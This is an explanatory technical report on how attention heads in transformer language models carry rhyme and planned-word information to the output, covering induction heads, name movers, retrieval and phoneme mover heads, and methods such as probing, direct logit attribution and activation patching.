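# Attention heads that carry a planned word to the output in transformer language models

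## How an attention head moves information, and what planning means here

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and six words separate "grab it" from "rabbit". To make the rhyme, information about the sound of the first line has to reach the position where the model produces the last word. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, only attention heads can move information from one position in the text to another, so some heads must carry the rhyme. It is harder to establish which heads do this and whether what they carry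 should be called a plan.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the newline. At each token's position in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token and passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no computing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current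 position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer consists of a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). The feed-forward layer does a great deal of processing, but only within one position, so its computation at "starving" has no access to the vector at "it".

Without attention heads, a model can predict the next token only from the current one. The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues consider has no layers, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Feed-forward layers would make that guess more elaborate, but they would still use only the current token. From "starving" alone, such a model might well predict an animal, but nothing would make it favor one that rhymes with "grab it".

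### The arithmetic of one head

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ when it arrives at the head's layer. The head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries the model learns in training. The first two produce a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, at the position that is doing the reading, and a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, at each position it might read from. The product of query and key gives a score for how well the two match, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares:

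$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's reading at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The sum runs only up to $i$ because a position can draw on itself and on earlier text, never on later text. (Working models also rescale the scores and mix in information about where each token stands, which makes no difference to the argument.)

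The other two matrices handle the content. Each position supplies a value vector, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix turns the average into something the head can add to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

Suppose, using invented numbers and leaving other tokens aside, that a head at "starving" gives a score of 4 to "it", 2 to the newline after it and 0 to "carrot". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the weights are roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The two-point difference in score between "it" and the newline makes the weight on "it" about seven times larger, and most of what the head adds at "starving" comes from the vector at "it". Information moves forward in the text because the head operates at the later token and reads from earlier ones.

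### Where to read and what to copy

The four matrices work in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the weights and nothing else, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head passes on from a position once the weights are there. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit, and they stress that the two are completely separable. Putting the steps together shows why:

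$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, (W_O W_V) \, x_j$$

The weights mix positions. The matrix $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector by itself, and it is the same matrix for every text.

This separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues often found in models with a single layer. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep in" and of "bay" after "keep at", looking back to "keep" in both cases. What it copies depends only on the word it looks back to, so it also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep in" and of "mind" after "keep at".

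The same paper illustrates this split with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. Each head can no longer change where it reads from, so it is a fixed linear map from the positions it reads to the position it writes to.

If we change the first line of the couplet to end in "fright", a head that reads the last word of that line could respond in two ways. Its attention weights might stay the same while the vector at the last word changes, so that the head delivers "-ight" where it used to deliver "-it". Or the weights might shift because the rhyme is different, so that the head reads from another position. Only a head of the second kind selects anything, and it selects among positions, which is not obviously the same as selecting among words. If the feed-forward layers at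 some position select "rabbit" over "habit", a head with fixed attention weights can move the result without having helped select it.

In a deep model, $x_j$ encodes more than the token at position $j$, because earlier layers have added to it. The key at "it" can therefore reflect a computed property, such as the fact that a line of verse ends here, and the value can carry another, such as the sound of the ending. Earlier heads can also feed later ones. If one head's output enters another's value, the two together still only move information, by a longer route, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If it enters a query or a key, it changes where the later head reads, which allows attention patterns that no chain of copying could produce.

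### Forward and backward planning

A model could rhyme well without planning if it wrote a sensible line and chose a rhyming word only at the end. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call this improvisation and report a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The paper's criteria for planning have two parts. An internal component must point towards a later word, and suppressing it early must change the next token, change at least one of the tokens in between and remove the later word from the output. Nothing in Gemma's processing of the couplet met both requirements. The researchers found components for sounds and components for compulsion ("had to grab", "must"), which combined only at the final token.

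The negative half of that result is arguably weak evidence about Gemma, because the test looks for components that point to a particular word and could miss a representation of the sound alone. The positive half matters more for attention heads. Even a model that improvises needs the sound of the first line at the end of the second, so some head has to bring it there, and finding a head that carries a rhyme therefore does not settle whether the model planned.

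*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating, at earlier positions, representations that encode properties of a later word, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the words before it. It calls planning successful when the representations causally affect the final word and the words in between make that word more likely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes causation in the definitions of both terms. Under its definitions, a model plans forward if its representation of a word or concept causes it to produce that word or concept more than one token later, and plans backward if the same representation causes it to produce a context that fits the word. The rest of this report uses these causal definitions because they are more useful for tracing how a planned word reaches the output.

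Forward planning can occur without backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to output "an", that is a simple case of backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well have a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from naming the city. That would be forward planning. But "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, there is probably no backward planning.

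In verse, the planned word's effect on the words leading up to it can be easy to see. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B a first line ending in "a bird's wing", and the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". At the end of the first line, they then added a steering vector, a direction in the residual stream that pushes the model towards another rhyme, and the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Everything after "above" changed, and "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" in a way that "where true joy will" does not.

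The definitions leave open how specific a plan has to be. In their rhyming experiments, Maar and colleagues mostly work with rhyme families, which are sets of words that rhyme, such as "night", "light" and "fright". A rhyme family restricts the last word of a line without determining it, so a head that carries only the rhyme family carries less information than one that carries a specific word. For example, both "rabbit" and "habit" could end a line that has to rhyme with "grab it".

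### Why decoding a word does not show that the model uses it

The easiest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations at one position and predicts a word the model will produce later. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain information about the later word. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is far from enough to show planning, and they give convincing counterexamples. A probe could perfectly predict the later outputs of a model that always outputs the same token, or that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but neither model needs a plan.

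Hanna and Ameisen also tested this with prompts that gave a language model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They used probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in all layers but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually remained. They changed activations at only one position, so heads could still read the rest of the original prompt, and a plan stored elsewhere would have survived. Still, I think the result is strong evidence that the decodable information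 at the last token was not driving the choice.

In a closely related case, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the last word of a rhyming couplet from the activations at the newline between its two lines. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, these probes did clearly better than probes on the words after the newline. But when they replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, the output of these two models hardly changed. They suggest that the two results can differ because a head at the newline may read the last word of the first line and copy its rhyme there, even though nothing later uses it.

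### Three positions and two links

That possibility shows why a route needs checking at both ends. Three positions matter:

| Position | In the carrot couplet | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme word | "it", at the end of the first line | sets the rhyme |
| Line break | the newline between the lines | possible store for the rhyme or the planned word |
| Output position | "starving", when the next word is "rabbit" | the model predicts the next token from here |

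The output position moves forward as the model writes. When the model predicts the first word of the second line, the output position is the line break. Ma and Rui number positions relative to the line break, which is 0. The rhyme word is then at −1 in Qwen3 and Llama-3, and at −2 in Gemma-3, which treats the comma at the end of the line differently.

A planning position is one whose activations represent a later word or rhyme and causally affect whether the model produces it. The rhyme word at the end of the first line meets this definition fairly easily, since swapping its activations for those of another word is almost the same as rewriting the line. Finding the rhyme represented at the line break is more informative, because a newline has no sound, so an attention head must have moved the rhyme information there.

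A route through the line break therefore takes two heads. One works at the line break and reads the rhyme word, and the other works at the output position and reads the line break. The second head must be in a later layer than the first, because a head can only read what earlier layers have written. A model can also skip the line break, with a head at the output position reading the rhyme word directly. Both routes can operate at once. Maar and colleagues found heads in Gemma 2 9B that read both positions from the second line. A "routing head" is any head that researchers claim carries planning information between positions, and the claim means little unless they specify which positions.

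### Transcoder features

Much of the evidence on Claude and Qwen consists of transcoder features. The neurons in a feed-forward layer tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the layer. It takes the layer's input $h$, computes $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and predicts the layer's output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. The vector $z$ is very long (163,840 entries per layer in the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3), and almost all of its entries are zero on any given text. Each entry is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to several later layers. Both groups trace how features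 influence one another while holding the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed. Their diagrams can therefore show what a head copies, but not why it attends where it does. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this limit when they studied how Claude finds the opposite of "small", because one crucial step appeared to work by changing where heads attend, which their method could not show.

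## Heads known to copy or retrieve

Before anyone looked for a head that carries a rhyme, researchers had described in detail attention heads that move names, facts, tasks and, in a small Llama model, the sounds of words. Anyone who claims that a head carries a planned word has to show that it does something these heads do not, or accept that planning uses ordinary copying heads.

### Induction heads

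An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this as the work of two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head reads the position just before it. Its query matches on position rather than content, and its output adds to the vector at B a record that A came before.
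2. At the second A, the query of the induction head encodes A. It matches the key at B, because the vector at B now contains that record, so most of the attention weight goes to B.
3. The induction head copies B into the vector at the second A, which raises B's score as the next token.

A single attention head could not continue the sequence A B … A with B. From the second A, it could attend to the first A, but copying that token would predict A again. The previous-token head changes the induction head's keys so that the induction head attends to B instead.

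Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and its output has to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on memorized phrases and can predict the second half only from the first. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01.

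Researchers usually test whether a model depends on these heads by ablation, which means switching a head off by replacing its output with zero or with its average. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on 34 transformers. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they define as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

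Two later training experiments bear on the definition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model trained with a penalty on prefix matching. It still learned to copy, by reading from positions one token away, so a search for the usual attention pattern would have missed how it copied. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying. They developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, which suggests that most of those heads are for copying.

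### Name movers and the copy score

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Mary, and the model gives it a higher final score than the other name 99.3% of the time. They used path patching (explained in the next section) to look for heads whose output directly changes these scores.

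Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out (the first number is the layer), and Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. At the last token, they place an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". The more they attend to a name, the more their output pushes the model towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

To check that these heads copy names in general, they devised the copy score. Take the vector $x_n$ at a name $n$ after the first feed-forward layer, and apply the head's output-value matrix as if the head attended to nothing else. Then convert the result into token scores with the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$:

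$$s = W_U \, W_O W_V \, x_n$$

The actual calculation also applies the model's final normalization. The copy score is the share of 1,000 cases in which $n$ is among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers have copy scores above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The copy score counts only literal copies, so a head that read "grab it" and promoted "rabbit" would score poorly, even if it did so reliably. Studying rhyme therefore requires a looser score that counts tokens that share a sound with the one the head reads.

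Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower those names' scores. Their copy score is 98% when the sign of the output-value matrix is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

A name mover would copy "John" just as well as "Mary", so other heads have to direct it to the right name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 do this. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). At the last token, they read from the second "John", and their output enters the name movers' queries. When the researchers replaced that output with one from a sentence about other people, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Most of the signal concerns the position of the first "John" rather than the name. The signal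 comes from heads at the second "John", two of which are induction heads. Here they indicate a position instead of predicting the next token, which their behavior on random tokens would not have suggested.

Wang and colleagues then switched off all three name movers at once, and the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The paper gives the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest effect after this ablation. Four of them closely resemble the originals, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the subject. Ablating a head can therefore have little effect even when that head normally performs most of a task. The full circuit of 26 heads recovers 87% of the model's performance, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, so the account is incomplete.

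*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later introduced a method for inferring a head's function from its weights. The method confirmed all five labels for positive and negative name movers, but also found that each of these heads implements many other relations. "Name mover" is therefore a fair description of what the heads do in one kind of sentence, but probably not of everything they do.

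### Heads that look up facts

When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the answer does not appear in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 such prompts in each of two models, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") over a window of several layers. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

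In their account, early feed-forward layers first add related words to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position and shapes the query there. In the upper layers, heads at the last position read the subject and write the answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output had the correct answer as its top token in 68.2% of prompts, versus 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

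These heads do more than pass on the most prominent content of the subject vector. In cases where the answer ranked first in an attention layer's output, it ranked about 1,000th on average when the researchers decoded the subject vector directly. Some of the knowledge seems to be in the heads' own weights. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose output-value matrix maps one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Most cases remain unexplained, but this check used raw token vectors, while the heads normally read vectors that earlier layers have enriched.

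*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that heads 9.8 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small attend to the country in questions about capital cities and move its name to the last position. Head 10.0 is also one of Wang and colleagues' name movers. In this account, the heads supply the input to the lookup, whereas Geva and colleagues find attention layers that write the answer itself. Similarly, when a model writes a rhyme, a head could bring the sound "-it" to the end of the second line, where later layers would use it to produce "rabbit", or the head could bring "rabbit" itself.

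A head can write possible answers without selecting the correct one. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes subject heads, which read the subject and write facts about it even when those facts don't answer the prompt, and relation heads, which promote many possible answers of the right type. Both types promote the correct answer, so their combined output can favor it even if no single head selects it. The components that contribute most to recall also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers do, so results from GPT-2 may not hold for Qwen.

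### Retrieval heads in long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, placed a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside thousands of tokens of unrelated text and asked each model about it. A head counts as retrieving a token from that sentence when the model produces the token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the text. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it retrieves. Across roughly 600 tests per model, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

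The score doesn't measure what a head writes, so a head could attend to the right token at the right moment and contribute nothing. The ablations make the label credible. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads pushed every model's score on the task below 50, while masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. With some retrieval heads masked, the model might mention the sandwich but omit the park, and with more masked, it made up a fluent answer. Masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question, but made little difference when the model answered immediately.

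*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same definition. Like the copy score, the definition would miss a head that carries rhymes, because the word the model produces differs from the word the head reads.

### Heads that carry a task

Some heads carry information about what to do with a word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They recorded each head's average output over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear, and inserted the average outputs one head at a time. The heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer are called function vector heads.

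The researchers selected ten of these heads in GPT-J. At the last token, the ten heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for the task. When the researchers added this vector to prompts with no examples, accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. When the prompt was "When I think of the word", followed by a word and "it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite in 67.7% of cases with the vector and 0.3% without it.

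The vector is an average over prompts with different answers, so it cannot be a copy of any one answer. It also loses its effect in late layers, which suggests that later computation has to act on it. A head that carried a rhyme family would also restrict the answer without supplying it.

Function vector heads and induction heads attend to similar positions, and researchers disagreed about which kind drives in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models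 above a billion parameters, removing only function vector heads badly hurt accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt, while removing only induction heads hurt it about as much as removing random heads.

The result depends on how one defines in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in the larger models, though the gap shrank with size. Induction heads can also be essential when the answer lies in a pattern in the text. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences, while ablating as many other heads made little difference. Many function vector heads in the Pythia models that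 Yin and Steinhardt studied behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later.

*Reading Without a Reader* reports that ablating the top induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models, but ablating the feed-forward layer beside it had a comparable or larger effect. This evidence does not show that attention contributes most to copying. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some function vector heads promote the correct answer and others suppress it, much as negative name movers suppress names.

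### From tokens to concepts

An induction head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translating words, because a translation may have a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. Their prompts contain random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. For each head, they took its output just before "waxwing" would recur and inserted it into a prompt without the first occurrence. They measured the probability of the word's second token.

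Concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the word they copy, where earlier layers have gathered its meaning, while ordinary induction heads (token heads) attend to its first. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms but left nonsense copying intact. Ablating token heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and some heads score fairly high as both types.

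The model predicts the second token one position after the point where the researchers inserted the head's output, so some later head must carry the information forward. This is close to forward planning, but differs greatly in that the word is already in the text and the model only has to repeat it.

### A head that moves sound in Llama 3.2

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) describe the closest known analogue of a rhyme-carrying head in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*. They first tested whether Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, represents sound at all, given that it was trained only on text. They trained a linear probe on the starting vectors of words' tokens to predict which of 44 English speech sounds (phonemes) each word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random vectors.

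To test whether the model uses this information, they changed it. The prompt was "Here are a few examples of words that rhyme with", followed by a word. Each phoneme has a direction in the probe. They took the word's starting vector $E$, subtracted the direction $\xi$ of its vowel and added the direction $\mu$ of another vowel:

$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

When the word was "leet", raising $c$ moved the model's predictions from words with the vowel of "leet" to words with the vowel of "let". The model therefore uses at least some of the sound information in the starting vector when it rhymes.

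To find the component that moves this information, they ran the model on pairs of prompts whose words have no rhyme in common. After "clean", the top prediction was "keen", and after "track", it was "back". They replaced the output of one head or feed-forward layer at a time with its output from the other prompt and measured how much this changed the model's choice between the two rhymes, on a scale up to 1. Head 13 of layer 12 had an effect of 0.48. The next largest effect was 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

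At the last token, this head, which McLaughlin and colleagues call a phoneme mover head, attends to the word that the model has to rhyme with. They decoded its output with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into token scores as if it were the model's final one. The top tokens sounded like the target word, sometimes in other scripts, such as an Arabic "sh" for "plush" and a Hindi "een" for "clean". The outputs for 5,742 words also had a phonetic structure, with voiced consonants separate from voiceless ones and vowels roughly in order from front to back. This evidence supports the name well, since it suggests that the head's output is closer to a sound than to any particular rhyming word.

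They then inspected 100 prompts by hand. They called the head's output coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens sounded similar to the target rhyme, and counted a prompt as a success if a correct rhyme was among the model's top ten predictions.

| | Coherent output | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rhyme in the top ten | 55% | 0% |
| No correct rhyme in the top ten | 25% | 18% |

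The model succeeded only when this head's output was coherent. It still failed in nearly a third of those cases, so other components probably have to turn the right sound into a word. The sample is small, and the researchers judged it themselves.

Two heads in layer 14 have almost the same attention pattern. When McLaughlin and colleagues set the output of all three heads to zero, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. Instead, it built words from pieces, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", and only some of the results rhymed. Leaving any one of the three intact restored normal rhyming, so no single head is necessary, just as GPT-2 small could work without its name movers.

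Unlike a couplet, this task names the word to rhyme with and asks for the rhyme immediately, so the head can read the word directly from the output position. The model doesn't have to write a second line first or store anything at a line break. A model that improvised its rhymes could use the same head at the end of the second line of a couplet.

### The standard of proof

The best-supported of these labels rest on a predictable attention pattern, a characterized output and a causal test. Attention alone is weak evidence because the model may never use what the head copies, as Ma and Rui suggest for the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3. A causal effect doesn't show what a head carries. S-inhibition heads strongly influence which name GPT-2 small produces, but they mostly carry a position, so someone with only the patching result could easily mistake them for heads that carry the name.

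The causal test also needs controls. Yin and Steinhardt compared their ablations with random ones and excluded heads that belonged to both groups, which reversed the apparent importance of induction heads for tasks with examples. Because backup heads can compensate for ablated ones, researchers should ablate similar heads together. They should also insert a head's output into another run to see whether it changes the answer.

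The attention pattern of a head that carries a rhyme to the end of a couplet must connect two specific positions, such as the rhyme word and the line break. The head's decoded output should favor words that rhyme with the first line, including words that do not occur in the text. Replacing that output, at the later position alone, with the head's output from a couplet with a different rhyme should change the word that ends the second line.

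## How researchers find the heads that matter

GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,200 attention heads, and many newer models have more. To find the few that carry a planned rhyme word to the output, researchers measure where heads attend, what they write, or how the model's output changes when the heads are altered. These methods often pick out different heads, mainly because a head's effect is the product of how much it attends to a position and the information it reads there.

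### Weight times value

Suppose a model is about to write the last word of a couplet, and we want to know what favors "light" over "sing". The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Each word has its own vector in the unembedding matrix, $u_{\text{light}}$ and $u_{\text{sing}}$. If a head at the output position gives attention weight $a$ to an earlier position $j$, that position adds $av$ to the difference, where

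$$v = (u_{\text{light}} - u_{\text{sing}})^\top \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

Here $v$ is a single number, the amount in logits that position $j$ would contribute if the head attended only to $j$. It ignores the model's final normalization and anything later layers do with the head's output.

Now change the rhyme in the first line. The weight becomes $a'$ and the value becomes $v'$. Since $a' = a + (a'-a)$ and $v' = v + (v'-v)$, we can multiply these out and subtract $av$:

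$$a'v' - av = (a'-a)\,v + a\,(v'-v) + (a'-a)(v'-v)$$

The term $(a'-a)v$ is the effect of reading more or less of the old content, and $a(v'-v)$ is the effect of finding new content at the old weight. The product of the two changes matters only when both the weight and the value move. Some invented numbers show how differently these terms can behave:

| Weight | Value in logits | $(a'-a)v$ | $a(v'-v)$ | $(a'-a)(v'-v)$ | Total |
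|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 → 0.25 | 4 → 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 → 0.9 | 4 → −4 | 0 | −7.2 | 0 | −7.2 |
| 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 → 0.1 | 4 → −4 | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.2 | −2.4 |

When a head's attention weight falls from 0.30 to 0.25 on a value that adds 4 logits at full weight, its contribution drops by 0.2 logits. If the weight stays at 0.9 but the value flips from +4 to −4, the contribution drops by 7.2 logits. And if the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on a value that adds almost nothing, the output barely changes. A large attention change is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect. The effects of the attention and value changes also can't be measured separately and added together. In the last row, doing so would give −5.6 logits instead of −2.4.

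A head's attention weights also have to add up to 1, so any weight one position loses goes to others. If the rhyme word and the line break both carry the rhyme and are each worth 4 logits, a head can shift its attention from one to the other without changing what it writes.

### Reading the attention weights

The search method that takes the least compute is to pick two positions and rank all heads by their attention weight from the later position to the earlier one. A single run of the model gives the weights for every head. Ma and Rui ranked heads in Gemma-3-27B this way, by attention from the line break to the rhyme word, after patching heads one at a time had shown nothing.

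This ranking measures $a$ but not $v$, so a head that gives the rhyme word a weight of 0.95 can rank high even if it copies the word's part of speech rather than its rhyme. The ranking also misses any head that picks up the rhyme from another position, such as a comma to which an earlier head has copied it.

A high weight can also mean that a head is doing very little. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. In many models it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Its value usually contributes little, so a head that puts a weight of 0.95 on it has almost no effect. Ranking heads by their largest weight, without fixing the position they read from, will therefore put many of these idle heads near the top.

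Another approach is to intervene on the model and rank heads by how much their attention changes. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed features at the position where Qwen-3 produces its rhyme, then selected the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most on average across couplets. This ranking measures $a'-a$. It suits their hypothesis that the features shape the queries of heads that fetch the rhyme, but it misses heads like the one in the second row of the table and can easily include heads like the one in the third. They therefore needed a separate test, described below under blocking, of whether the shift in attention affects the rhyme.

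### What a head writes towards a word

Direct logit attribution computes the dot product of a head's output at the output position with a word's unembedding vector, or with the difference between two words' unembedding vectors. The result is the sum over all positions of attention weight times value, $av$, and computing it requires no intervention.

The numbers are only approximately in logits, because GPT-2 small normalizes the residual stream just before it computes the logits, and the scale depends on everything else in the stream. The method is therefore better for comparing heads on one prompt than for predicting how much removing a head will change the logits. Wang and colleagues tried to approximate the normalization, but this was complicated and produced similar results, so they used the plain dot products for their name movers.

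Direct attribution also leaves out every indirect effect, which is a serious drawback for studying rhyme. A head at the line break writes to the residual stream there, and the logits at that position are for the first word of the second line. The head therefore contributes nothing directly to the last word, even if the rhyme depends on it. Direct attribution can also understate the role of heads at the output position. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, later feed-forward layers turn what the heads copy into predictions of specific words, so direct attribution would probably assign much of the effect to those layers.

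### Patching a head's output

Activation patching measures indirect effects as well. For a single head and a pair of couplets with different rhymes, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the second couplet and store the head's output at one position.
2. Run it on the first couplet, but replace the head's output at that position with the stored one.
3. Let the model compute everything that follows, and measure how far the result has moved towards the second rhyme.

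The result is the head's total effect from that position, through all paths. The position matters because the same head can bring the rhyme to the line break and do something unrelated one token later. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticizes automated methods for assuming that a head in a circuit contributes equally at every position.

The choice of replacement for a head's output determines what the experiment tests. Replacing the output with zeros also removes anything in it that later layers depend on for every text, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They preferred to substitute the head's average output over many sentences. This removes only the information that varies among those sentences, so they used sentences with three unrelated names. An average over sentences from the task itself would still have contained the information that one of the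 names occurs twice.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show that a head's measured effect can depend on what replaces its activations. They gave GPT-2 short prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, and the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they disturbed one head by adding noise to the number in the prompt, this fell to 82.5%. When they instead used the head's activations from a prompt with a different number, it was 88.0%. They speculate that the head helps the model recognize that the preceding token is a number. If so, the noise destroys that information, while a different number preserves it.

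A swap between two rhymes works like the swap between two numbers. It reveals heads that carry information about which rhyme is due, but not heads that only signal that some rhyme is due. A head of the second kind could be essential for writing couplets and still have no effect in the experiment.

Every patch also puts the model in a state it would not reach on its own. This is clearest when the patch replaces a head's output with zeros, but using an output from another couplet also leaves the model with one rhyme in the patched head and the old rhyme everywhere else, and later layers may respond oddly to the conflict. Ma and Rui acknowledge a related problem: their patches can't fully settle whether Gemma normally reads the rhyme at the line break or only responds to it when a patch inserts it there.

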